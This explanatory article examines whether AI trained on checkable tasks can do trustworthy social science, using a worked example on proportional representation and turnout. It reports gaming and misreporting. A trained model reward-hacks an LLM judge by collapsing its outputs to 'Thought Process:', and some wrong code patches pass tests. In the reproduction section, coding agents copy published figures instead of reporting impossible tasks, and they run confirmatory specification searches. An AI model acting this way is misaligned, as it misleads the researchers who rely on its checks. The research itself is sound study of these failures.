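# Can AI Trained on Checkable Tasks Produce Trustworthy Social Science and Political Theory?

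## What does it mean for an answer to be checkable?

A large language model learns to produce text by predicting what comes next in a very large body of writing. Much of the training that developers now do after this stage uses problems whose answers a machine can check, such as a sum with a known result, a program that has to pass a set of tests, or a proof that other software can verify. Mathematics and programming have many such problems. Social science, the empirical study of how people and institutions behave, has them in only part of its work, and political theory, the study of how people ought to govern themselves, has hardly any. How far one can trust an AI system's work in these fields therefore depends partly on what a check consists of and how much of a social or political question it can cover.

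AI has already produced major results in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes from press coverage that 377 more results followed in October, most of them from a single prompt. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof, found by working with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Specialists could certify the proof within a day because they had a way to check it. Systems with this record are natural candidates for research on elections, poverty or law, but most claims about society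 come with no such way to check them.

### Rewards from a rule and rewards from a model

The training method goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a term that *Tulu 3* (2024), a technical report on a family of open language models, introduced. The model receives a problem, x, and samples several responses to it. A short program picks the final answer out of each response, y, and compares it with a reference answer. Stripped of notation that Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, use for other purposes, the reward is

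r(x, y) = 1 if the final answer in y matches the reference answer to x, and 0 otherwise.

Training then makes the responses that scored 1 more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, as *ReSyn* (2026) describes. A score that a rule computes this way is called a verifiable reward. The reference answer stands in for ground truth, a correct answer that does not depend on who or what is judging.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a common version of the adjustment that compares each response with the others in its group. It subtracts the group's average reward from the response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the model samples eight responses and two are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all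 eight are right, or all eight wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The formula also ignores the reasoning, so a response that reaches the right number through a bad argument still gets a reward of 1.

The early gains were modest. In *Tulu 3*, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 84.3 to 87.6, but a 70-billion-parameter model's score stayed at 93.5.

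Many requests have no reference answer. For these, developers train a reward model, a second model that learns from human preferences between responses and then scores new ones. Yin and colleagues write its score as r_φ(x, y), where φ stands for the parameters the reward model has learned. Although this formula looks like the one for the rule, the reward model estimates how much people would like a response instead of comparing it with something settled beforehand. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, favors the rule wherever there is a choice, because a program that runs tests returns the same score every time and can't be swayed by flattery, while a model in training can find and exploit flaws in a learned scorer. The guide also acknowledges that rules mostly can't score open-ended helpfulness.

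*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses the term "semi-verifiable reward" for a case between these two. Someone writes a list of criteria for a good response, a language model acting as judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and a weighted combination of the marks becomes the reward. For an essay on electoral reform, one criterion might be that the essay separates correlation from causation. Each mark is a judgment, even though the resulting number looks as firm as the output of a rule. The paper tests its judges against a more trusted "golden" judge and cautions that agreement between the two does not establish that either is correct.

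Rule-based checkers also make mistakes. One that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers mathematically identical to the reference. Software tests tend instead to accept wrong answers. An automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests despite being known to be wrong on 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real programs. These errors do the most damage when the model can learn to trigger them. In one experiment with a language model as judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs shrank to the words "Thought Process:", which the judge had been accepting as a good answer.

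The Riemann proof probably went through the most demanding check in use, and even that check relied on human reading for one step. Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language in which software tests whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof runs to 17 million lines. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code successfully, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. The assurance that Mathlib's statement is the right one came from experts in Lean and number theory who had vetted it. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that Lean can certify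 that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the problem people had in mind.

This gap is narrow for the Riemann hypothesis because its statement is short and specialists agree on how to state it. Questions about society rarely have a short, agreed statement, and people disagree about whether they can be given one.

### The example of proportional representation

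Does proportional representation raise turnout, and should a country adopt it? Under proportional representation (PR), parties win seats roughly in proportion to their votes. Under plurality rules, the candidates with the most votes win the seats. Turnout is the share of voters who cast a ballot.

Answering this question requires answering at least six smaller ones, each harder to check than the one before: Does the code for the analysis run? Do the numbers reproduce? Is the effect causal? Would it hold elsewhere? Does turnout measure what matters? Is adoption right?

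A computer can check on its own whether code runs. When a person or an AI loads election returns and fits a statistical model, the result is either an estimate or an error message. This test takes almost no effort but establishes very little, because a script that confuses residents with registered voters may run as smoothly as a correct one.

Reproduction means obtaining a study's reported results again from the same data, with or without its original code. *Proportionality and Turnout* (Eggers 2013) reports that PR raised turnout in French municipal elections by about one percentage point, from about 69% to 70%. Another analyst can try to get that figure from the same data, and a program can compare the two numbers, so the published estimate can serve as the reference answer in r(x, y). A match verifies only the calculation, because a faithful reproduction of a study with a faulty design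 gives the same faulty result.

Nobody has an answer key for the claim that PR caused the increase. Researchers have repeatedly found higher turnout in countries with PR, but Eggers points out that these countries also tend to have more parties, larger districts and more frequent coalition governments. Politicians also choose electoral systems strategically, for reasons that may be related to turnout. A study therefore needs identification, the part of a research design that justifies reading a statistical association as cause and effect. For this, Eggers used a regression discontinuity design based on a French law that required PR in municipalities of 3,500 or more inhabitants and plurality voting in smaller ones. A town of 3,400 people should resemble a town of 3,600 in most things apart from the electoral rule, so a jump in turnout at the threshold is evidence of the rule's effect.

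A mechanism could explain the jump in turnout. With two parties and a single seat, one vote can be decisive only when the parties are tied. With four seats and a standard proportional formula, it can be decisive when a party has one eighth, three eighths, five eighths or seven eighths of the vote, so parties have a reason to campaign even when everyone knows who will come first. This fits Eggers's finding that turnout rose only in towns where elections were not very competitive.

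The design had a weakness because the size of the council and the mayor's salary also changed at 3,500 inhabitants, as did a gender parity rule from 2001. Eggers looked at other population thresholds where salaries rose and found weak signs of a jump there too, but in close contests rather than lopsided ones. The jump at 3,500 was also largest in the towns where the parity rule should have mattered least. This is good evidence that the electoral rule caused the jump, but a critic could still dispute the argument, and no program checks whether it is right.

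Eggers expected that lowering the population threshold for PR lists would raise turnout. A 2013 reform extended these lists, with compulsory gender parity, to municipalities of 1,000 or more inhabitants. This allowed something close to a replication, a test of a study's claim on new data. *Les effets de la généralisation de la proportionnelle aux élections municipales* (Bono and Brouard, 2026) compared towns on either side of the new threshold in the 2014 and 2020 elections. In uncontested races, the new system lowered turnout by 2 to 3 points, and blank and spoiled ballots rose by up to 16 points. Their explanation is that voters used to the flexibility of plurality voting now had to accept or reject a whole list.

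The two findings are compatible. The towns in the later study were smaller, and the chance of winning a few proportional seats cannot motivate a second list to campaign where none exists. But a reader who extended Eggers's result from lopsided races to uncontested ones would have predicted the largest turnout gains in the places where turnout fell. Researchers could discover this error because France carried out the reform. A country considering PR for its national parliament has no such trial to consult, and results from French villages are a poor substitute.

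The blank ballots also raise a doubt about how to measure turnout. Someone who casts a blank ballot counts as having voted under the usual definition, so a fall of 2 or 3 points in turnout understates how many people stopped expressing a choice. Turnout also depends on whether analysts divide by registered voters, eligible voters or all adults. Where the law excludes many adults, turnout among the eligible can be high while much of the population has no say. Researchers could survey people about why they left their ballots blank, but the results couldn't settle whether a blank ballot cast in protest should count as participation, because that depends on the purpose of measuring participation.

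The last question is whether adopting the list system is right. Bono and Brouard find that it raised the share of women among candidates and elected councillors by 7 to 8 percentage points, left the share of women among mayors unchanged and added only about 0.1 candidates per seat. In 2025 France extended the system to all its municipalities. The aims stated in the bill's title were democratic vitality, municipal cohesion and parity (Lingemann's 2025 report to the National Assembly, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*). Even if everyone accepted every figure, a legislator who regards equal representation of women as a demand of justice could vote for the law, and a colleague who cares most about the voter's freedom to choose among individuals could vote against it. Bono and Brouard warn that the extension will probably amplify the "democratic costs" nationwide,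 but calling them costs already involves a value judgment.

Some recommendations can be worse than others because they rest on a false premise or contradict themselves, and a careful reader can catch both faults. But two recommendations without these faults can still conflict, and then there is no reference answer to check them against.

The ordering is rough, since a blatant contradiction in an argument about justice may be easier to spot than a subtle flaw in a causal design. It still matters for training because verifiable rewards can be based directly on whether code runs and numbers match, but are much less reliable for anything further along the ordering. Any other improvement from RLVR has to come through transfer, where training on one kind of task improves performance on another.

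### Social science, institutional design and political theory

The example involves three fields that are easy to confuse. Empirical social science studies what happens and why, such as whether turnout rose in French towns and whether proportional representation was the cause. Institutional design looks for rules that would serve a given set of goals. The French reform tied parity to lists that voters could not alter, and a designer might ask whether another ballot could elect as many women without leading so many people to spoil their papers. Political theory examines the goals themselves, including what equal representation requires and how much weight a government should give it against a voter's freedom of choice.

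A design can be tested in a way that a theory of justice cannot, because a government can adopt it and compare the results with the stated aims. The test is slow and expensive, and the comparison faces all the difficulties of causal inference. Design and empirical research are also both subject to reflexivity, meaning that theories about people can change the behaviour they describe. Suppose party organisers read that turnout falls under plurality rules in towns with a clear favourite, and start canvassing there. The gap between the two systems narrows, and a finding that was correct when published no longer holds. Proving a theorem about prime numbers does not change how they are distributed. Even a perfect record of past results would therefore be an unreliable answer key for questions about the future of a society whose members can read it.

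### Trustworthy work

Only some claims in social science and political theory can be checked with a single test of correctness, so "trustworthy" has to mean something broader than "correct". Work in these fields is trustworthy if it is accurate where the truth is known, if its conclusions stay the same when irrelevant cues change, and if others can inspect it.

We can demand accuracy wherever there is ground truth to compare with. If a system cannot recover Eggers's one-point estimate from Eggers's own data, we have no reason to rely on its views about electoral reform. We can demand stability much more widely, because we can test it without knowing the right answer. If a campaigner for PR and an opponent give a system the same data and ask the same question, each in their own words, it should give both the same estimate. The estimate should change when the data or the definition of turnout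 changes. Stability alone is weak evidence, because a system can give everybody the same wrong answer.

An answer is open to inspection when other people can see the data, the code, the choices made and the values behind a recommendation, and can follow them well enough to object. The Riemann proof meets this requirement in an unusual way. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the checks, but Torres observes that the checks do not explain the proof, and people still have to work out its ideas. Mathematicians can accept that for a time because the checkers have verified every step. An analysis of elections has no such guarantee, so it depends more on human readers. When a system recommends that a country adopt PR, readers cannot score the recommendation as right or wrong, but they can ask which studies it relies on, whether it took into account what happened in the uncontested races,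 and how many lost votes it treated as acceptable for each additional woman on a council.

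## Does training on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones?

There is no answer key for advice on whether a country should adopt proportional representation. That would matter much less if training a model to recover figures like Eggers's turnout estimate also improved its advice on such questions.

For that to happen, skill has to carry over both to new subjects and to questions without an answer key. A question about contract law differs in subject from a sum, but an examiner can still mark the answer right or wrong, which isn't possible for an essay on electoral reform. In controlled experiments, Yin and colleagues tested mainly whether gains reach tasks without an answer key, while Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested mainly whether gains reach new subjects. Neither team tested social science itself.

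### Separating the questions from the reward

When a model trained on mathematics with a rule-based reward differs from one trained on conversation with a reward model, it is hard to tell whether the prompts or the reward caused the difference. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that had only learned to predict text, using the same optimisation method and 5,000 prompts in every run, and changed only the reward and the source of the prompts.

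The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions with reference answers (mostly science and engineering, with some business, economics and history), or open-ended chat requests. A rule checked the mathematics, and a small verifier model compared answers to the web questions with the reference answers. A reward model can score any response, including a mathematical solution, so the experimenters could also use one instead of either checker without changing the prompts.

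They tested the trained models on problems with known answers, including MATH500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science), and on two sets of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. For the open-ended requests, an LLM judge (a language model that grades or compares outputs) chooses between the trained model's reply and a competitor's. The table gives the main scores in percent.

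| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 43.4 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, rule | 79.8 | 43.4 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 49.0 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier model | 77.6 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 45.5 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 49.0 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

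Training on mathematics with a rule-based reward raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9. Training on chat with a reward model raised it to 61.2, and the chat-trained model came within a point of the maths-trained model on MATH500, although its training used no reference answers.

One way to measure transfer is to divide the gain from indirect training by the gain from direct training. On AlpacaEval, maths training gained 25.6 points and chat training gained 56.9, so maths training achieved 45% of the direct gain. This transfer is partial because the model improved at something it did not practise, but much less than it would have with practice. The share depends heavily on the test, and on Arena-Hard it is 71%. In the opposite direction, chat training achieved 93% of what maths training gained on MATH500.

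Training on more checkable questions did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, a model of the same size that other researchers trained on 230,000 verified questions from many subjects, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Training with the reward model on only 1,000 chat prompts produced a score of 34.8.

Changing the reward while keeping the same prompts added 4.4 AlpacaEval points on mathematics and 12.7 on the web questions. The gain was probably larger on the web questions because only the reward model scores how well an answer explains its result. Two explanations of inflation can reach the same figure but differ greatly in how well they explain it, whereas two correct solutions to a competition problem differ little in ways a reader cares about.

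Developers can do both kinds of training. A model trained first on mathematics scored by a rule, and then on chat scored by the reward model, reached 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard. Its AlpacaEval score of 48.8 was still well below that of a model trained only on chat.

### How much of the gain is real?

Some of these improvements may come from how answers are scored. A model can work out the right answer but be marked wrong for its format, so training that teaches only formatting can appear to teach reasoning. Yin and colleagues checked this on MATH500. Before training, 1.8% of the model's answers had sound reasoning in the wrong format, and 26.6% had faulty reasoning. Maths training cut these shares to 0.6% and 19.6%, so formatting accounts for about 1.2 points of an 8.2-point gain.

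The programming results are harder to take at face value. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 58.5% before maths training and the 8-billion-parameter model only 32.9%. Both scored above 80% afterwards. The larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at programming, so its low starting score probably reflects how it presented its code. If so, much of its 54-point gain came from recovering an ability it already had. The AlpacaEval baseline of 4.3 may be low for a similar reason. A model that has only learned to continue text may ramble where a judge expects a reply, and maths training may have taught it, among other things, to answer the question and stop.

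The open-ended scores also depend on which model is the judge. When the experimenters replaced their judge with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 21.9 and the maths-trained model's from 29.9 to 8.9. The models' ranking stayed the same, and the chat-trained model also kept its lead on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting. This is decent evidence that the chat-trained model writes better replies.

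These benchmarks are weak evidence about social science, because the judge compares replies with each other and not with the facts. Suppose two models answer a question about proportional representation. One says that it raises turnout and gives four reasons, while the other reports the mixed French results and declines to generalise. A judge that favours confident, well-organised prose could easily prefer the first answer. The reward model also learned from human preferences, so the training may encourage the same fault that the test overlooks. The benchmarks also test single replies, whereas an empirical study involves a long series of choices about data and method, any of which can spoil the result.

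### Gains in law, finance and medicine

Hu and colleagues kept the answer keys and changed the subject. They collected 18 open models that other developers had improved with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and code, and compared each with the model it started from. Their 16 benchmarks included five in what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning: legal, financial and medical questions, and claims to check against tables. For each subject they computed the average change in accuracy,

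Δ = Σ N(t) × R(t) × [A_after(t) − A_before(t)] / Σ N(t) × R(t),

where N(t) is the number of questions in benchmark t, R(t) the number of times the model took it, and A the share it answered correctly. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code. On knowledge-intensive questions they lost 0.3.

Hu and colleagues explain this by the structure of the reasoning. Mathematics and code proceed by fixed logical steps with precise rules, while a legal or financial question may require someone to read a long document, pick out loosely connected facts and weigh conflicting evidence. Much of social science is more like these legal and financial questions than like mathematics.

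Existing models differ in many ways besides the subject of their training, so the team also ran their own experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-intensive questions. None improved significantly outside its own area. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in that subject and lost 1.8 elsewhere.

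The copy trained on knowledge-intensive questions became better at mathematics but significantly worse at knowledge-intensive questions. Writing thousands of social science questions with definite answers and rewarding models for getting them right may therefore not solve the transfer problem. Practice on some of these questions may do little to improve performance on others, because the subjects share no common method in the way that algebra and geometry do.

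There are reasons to be cautious about the averages. One of the 18 models, Fino1-8B, was trained on finance, and its score on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, fell from 3.3% to 1.3%. The answers on PubMedQA are "yes", "no" or "maybe", so random guessing should score about a third. The scoring program almost certainly failed to recognise most of the model's answers, so the fall is not evidence about medical reasoning. The individual results also vary widely. Two coding models from the same family, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, changed by −23 and +24 points respectively outside their training area. When the team repeated the maths experiment with a different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model gained 1.4 points outside mathematics, a small but statistically significant improvement.

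Still, the experiment by Yin and colleagues supports the same conclusion on the closest test, GPQA, where maths training with a rule left the 4-billion-parameter model's score unchanged at 43.4%. The two teams' findings can be reconciled by their models' different starting points. The model that Hu and colleagues trained had already learned from the worked reasoning of a stronger system, DeepSeek-R1, so it had less of the general habit of careful reasoning left to acquire than the raw model Yin and colleagues started from, which had almost all of it to gain.

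### What frontier models do well and badly

The leading companies' models are far larger and have had far more of this training. Much of the public evidence on them comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models tasks that people have also done and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can handle. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

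The time-horizon tasks were mostly checkable. The newsletter Understanding AI observed in April 2026 that they were well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, unlike a lot of human work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress had sped up since 2024, but cautions that tasks whose correctness is harder to verify may not have had the same speed-up. METR has also become careful about this distinction. In a summary that Anthropic could review and edit, METR (2026) called the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks" and made no claim about other tasks.

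*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, covers abilities that matter for AI research. Citing MIT Technology Review, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one of these, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful.

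Designing an evaluation resembles work in social science. The designer has to decide what ability to measure, find tasks that require it and rule out ways of scoring well without it, and much the same problems arise in designing a survey of political trust. The finding deserves some caution, though, because we have it only second-hand and because "useful" was the opinion of specialists who already had plenty of evaluations of their own. They could have called a design not useful because it made no sense or only because it needed one more revision.

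An earlier METR report, *June 2026 progress report* (2026), found a similar contrast. Agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a job that would take people weeks, but were significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or a model of what an adversary would do. Anticipating adversaries is particularly important in institutional design because parties and officials look for ways around any new rule.

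The evidence is consistent with training on checkable tasks having produced coding ability but not judgment, but it also fits other explanations. Judgment tasks may be harder for both people and machines. Models may also be improving at them from a lower starting point, and a shortfall measured at a single date doesn't show how fast.

### Rating philosophical arguments

Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another of the November tasks. The task was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which METR (2026) had used two months earlier to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1. LMCA is meant to measure skill at questions that have no answer key.

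Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if it has no accessible correct answer and no agreed method for finding one, but people can still make progress on it by argument. For example, it is a conceptual question which properties a voting rule should have, but not whether a given list of properties contradicts itself, because mathematics can settle that. They reasoned that people who disagree about a theory can often agree about whether a particular objection to it is good. So each item in the dataset consists of a short text that takes a position, a critique of that text, and expert ratings of the critique from 0 to 1 on criteria including centrality, strength, correctness, clarity and overall quality.

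One position text supports approval voting, under which people may vote for as many candidates as they approve of, partly because it frees them from strategic voting. In the critique, a voter named Alice likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is sure that C will lose and fears that B might beat A, she should vote for A alone, so she still has to think strategically. Four experts rated this critique almost perfectly correct but gave it only 0.27 to 0.35 overall, because they considered the point only moderately central to the case for approval voting. They could agree on this without agreeing about which voting system is best.

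Models can misjudge much simpler items. Another text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the premise about Bertie already contains an "ought". The experts rated this critique at or close to zero, because reporting someone's moral belief is not itself a moral claim. The moral claim enters with the premise that all her beliefs are true. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the critique 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. It recognised a standard objection but did not check whether it applied. A system that writes political theory this way would produce criticisms that sound expert but don't apply to the arguments they address.

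Cooper and colleagues found that more capable models generally agreed more closely with the experts, but that "thinking", the long reasoning models write before they answer, mostly did not help. Training on mathematics strengthens this kind of reasoning, so the result counts against strong transfer, at least for the models of 2025. Worked examples in the prompt led models to reason more thoroughly and avoid some of the errors.

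The dataset has since grown to 1,461 arguments. Epoch AI publishes the scores, which are the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A perfect correlation would score 100, but because the experts disagree with each other, the benchmark's creators estimate that the practical ceiling is about 85. They based this estimate on about 50 arguments, each rated independently by four to six people.

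A high score on LMCA means that a model agrees with a small group of raters. In the 2025 version, one researcher rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the next most active rater covered 211. When experts disagreed sharply, they discussed the item and could revise their ratings, which probably removed some plain mistakes but may also have brought the group closer to a shared taste. A model could also do fairly well by recognising who wrote each critique, because those written by language models were disproportionately weak and the long ones by LMCA's creators were almost always strong.

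### Training judgment directly

If transfer is only partial, developers can try to train the missing skills directly. That requires a grader for the responses, and every available grader can fail in its own way.

Expert ratings are one possible source. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a model trained on such ratings to rate critiques without writing out its reasoning first. Its agreement with the experts on new critiques rose considerably. The improvement held on rewritten versions of the critiques, so the judge was not relying on style alone. The researchers hope the method will lead to reward models for conceptual reasoning.

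However, most of the improvement came from spotting poor critiques, many of them written by models. A strong model needs a grader that can tell a good argument from an excellent one, since it rarely needs feedback that its worst argument is bad. If the grader's scores for several good arguments differ only by noise, the within-group comparison magnifies those differences by dividing by their spread, and the model is trained on noise.

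Rubrics make grading more specific by giving the judge a list of criteria to mark one at a time. But a response can meet the wording of a criterion without meeting its purpose. An essay may earn the mark for separating correlation from causation with one sentence, then treat every correlation it cites as causal. Whoever writes the rubric also has to anticipate what a good answer would contain, so an original argument about political representation that they hadn't thought of earns no marks for its originality.

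A developer can instead ask a strong model to grade the whole response. This avoids a fixed list, but the grader passes on its own mistakes to the model being trained. If Claude Opus 4 had been grading critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument, it would have rewarded the wrong one, and the model would have learned to imitate it. A second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes, which is doubtful when both learned from much the same text. Reward models may also learn to favor agreement, since people often prefer replies that agree with them.

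OpenAI has tried to train a model's character instead of its arguments. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations that put pressure on traits such as honesty, openness to correction, fairness and humility about what one knows. Some test whether the model overstates a scientific conclusion, and others whether it applies the same standards of governance to different people. They mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary training and compared the result with a model trained with the same amount of computation but without it.

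The trained model did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, which covered areas such as deception, reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring), sycophancy and health advice. Training on health conversations alone improved behaviour outside health, and training without any health or science conversations still improved health answers, as scored against rubrics written by physicians. The model also resisted prompts meant to steer it toward harmful behaviour.

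These results look much better than those of Hu and colleagues, and the difference makes sense if conduct transfers more easily than knowledge. Admitting uncertainty can take the same form in medicine and economics, but identifying which estimate is uncertain, and why, requires understanding the particular study. Even a perfectly candid model could miss that mayors' salaries changed at the same population threshold as the electoral rule.

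The grader matters here too, but OpenAI's account does not describe the one that scored the training conversations. A grader meant to reward humility may reward hedging. A model could then seem humble by qualifying every statement equally, including both the one-point rise in French towns and a forecast for a national parliament, although only the forecast deserves serious doubt. Benchmarks of honesty and deception might not detect this, and readers still would not know how much to rely on each claim.

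### Which findings might not hold for larger models

Yin and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, mostly from one family, and limited them to fairly short responses without extended reasoning. Hu and colleagues examined models of up to 32 billion parameters but trained only much smaller ones themselves. The exact figures should not be applied to frontier systems. The 45% share on AlpacaEval, for instance, comes from training that began with a model barely able to hold a conversation, and no company trains its leading model on 5,000 competition problems alone.

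The losses outside the training area are also a doubtful guide to how frontier models will behave. A small model that practises only mathematics may lose some of what it knew about law, but a developer can guard against this by mixing many subjects and several kinds of reward. Even in the small models, adding chat prompts to the mathematics preserved the maths gains and produced most of the gains in conversation. Hu and colleagues report that larger models showed a wider gap between gains inside and outside their training area. That would be a bad sign for frontier models, but the comparison covers only a few model families, whose results vary widely from one size to the next.

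The advantage of direct practice over transfer is more likely to persist. Yin and colleagues found it at both model sizes they tested in full and under two judges, and METR's split between coding and judgment is at least consistent with it. Unlike METR's comparison, the small experiments controlled the cause. Each of Yin and colleagues' runs with a 4-billion-parameter model took about three hours on eight processors. The same experiment on a frontier model would require a company to train several versions of its most expensive product, changing only the questions or the reward.

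## Can AI verify published social science?

Checking a published study is the part of social science most like the tasks developers train AI models on, because the published number can serve as the answer key. So if AI systems are reliable anywhere in social science, they should be reliable here.

How hard it is to verify a study depends on what the AI system is given. If it has the data and original code, it mainly has to get the code to run. If it has the data and a description of the method, it has to write the code itself. If it has to find new data and test the claim again, it is doing a replication, and its result is no longer expected to match a published number.

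### With the data and the code

Social scientists' code is often hard for others to run because it refers to folders on the author's own computer or needs software that has since changed. REPRO-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, gave early AI systems 112 papers from economics and political science journals, with their data and code, and tested whether the systems could assess each paper's reproducibility. The best score was 36.6%, and reaching it took considerable engineering specifically for this task. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) found that researchers using the chatbots of the time were no better at this kind of assessment than researchers working without AI.

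Coding agents, which write and run code, read the results and continue without step-by-step instruction, have done much better. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark of 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The researchers first ran the original code three times and kept only results that were identical each time, so a wrong answer comes from the agent, not the study. They also included ten impossible tasks, for which necessary data or code were missing and the right answer was to report this.

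The researchers removed identifying details from the materials and gave the agents no web access. In a second round, the agents also received the published article. The table gives average percentages over three runs.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks correct, without the article | 93.4 | 62.1 |
| Tasks correct, with the article | 94.5 | 65.4 |
| Whole papers correct, without the article | 78.0 | 35.8 |
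| Whole papers correct, with the article | 80.4 | 41.4 |
| Impossible tasks recognised, without the article | 100 | 100 |
| Impossible tasks recognised, with the article | 63.3 | 90.0 |

A paper counts as correct only if all its tasks are correct, and the papers have about four tasks each. With 93.4% accuracy per task, Claude Code would get all four right about 76% of the time if errors were independent, which is close to its actual 78.0%.

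Without the article, Codex gave no answer on 17.8% of tasks, usually because it could not fix a missing software package or a file path that existed only on the author's machine. Claude Code fixed every such problem. About a quarter of the answers Codex did give were wrong, so broken code doesn't explain all of its errors.

Neither agent seems to have relied on memory. Claude Code scored slightly higher on papers published after its training data ended than on earlier ones, and it could name the title, authors, journal and year of only 11.1% of the papers.

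The drop on the impossible tasks is the most worrying result. Claude Code recognised that the task was impossible in all 30 attempts (ten tasks, three runs each) without the article, but in only 19 with it. Alizadeh and colleagues explain that the agents tended to copy the number they were supposed to be checking from the article instead of reporting that they could not compute it.

This is hard to see in the overall score because the ten tasks are a small part of the benchmark. On the other 211, Claude Code's accuracy rose by about three points when it had the article. Some of that gain may be legitimate, since an article can clarify which file to run first or what a variable means, but some may come from copying. A program that compares only final answers can't distinguish a copied number from a computed one, just as training that checks only the result gives full reward to a bad argument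 that reaches the right one. Anyone using an agent as an independent check should therefore hide the published results from it, or at least look for the calculation behind each number.

The wording of a prompt can also make the check unreliable. When a prompt prioritized matching the published results over faithfully running the supplied code, the agents could slip into what Alizadeh and colleagues call confirmatory specification search, trying different versions of an analysis until one matches. An agent that checked Eggers's turnout estimate this way might vary the range of town sizes around the 3,500 threshold until it got the published effect of one percentage point, then report a successful reproduction. The framing was subtle, so a researcher who casually asks an agent to "confirm" a finding could unintentionally cause the same problem.

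### With the data but not the code

An agent that reruns the original code repeats every choice in it, including those not described in the article. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the article's description was enough to reproduce the results, using 48 economics and political science papers that people had already verified as reproducible.

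A language model extracted a description of the methods from each article and made blank copies of the article's tables. An agent then received the description, the blank tables and the data, and wrote a new program to fill in each table. The agent never saw the article, the original code or the results. In early versions, models had access to the results and often copied them, as Claude Code did on the impossible tasks. The researchers therefore audited which files each agent had opened and whether it had typed in numbers without computing them.

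An ordinary program compared the new tables with the originals, cell by cell. The three best agents' coefficients (the estimated effects) had the same sign as the originals about 85% to 91% of the time. More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients also fell within 1.96 standard errors of the published values.

This second test is lenient because a standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another, while a faithful reimplementation uses the same sample and should match almost exactly. If Eggers's one-point effect had a standard error of 0.4, for example, an estimate of 0.3 would pass, although it is less than a third of the size and not statistically significant. Kohler and colleagues also graded more strictly, giving an A only for deviations of up to 2%.

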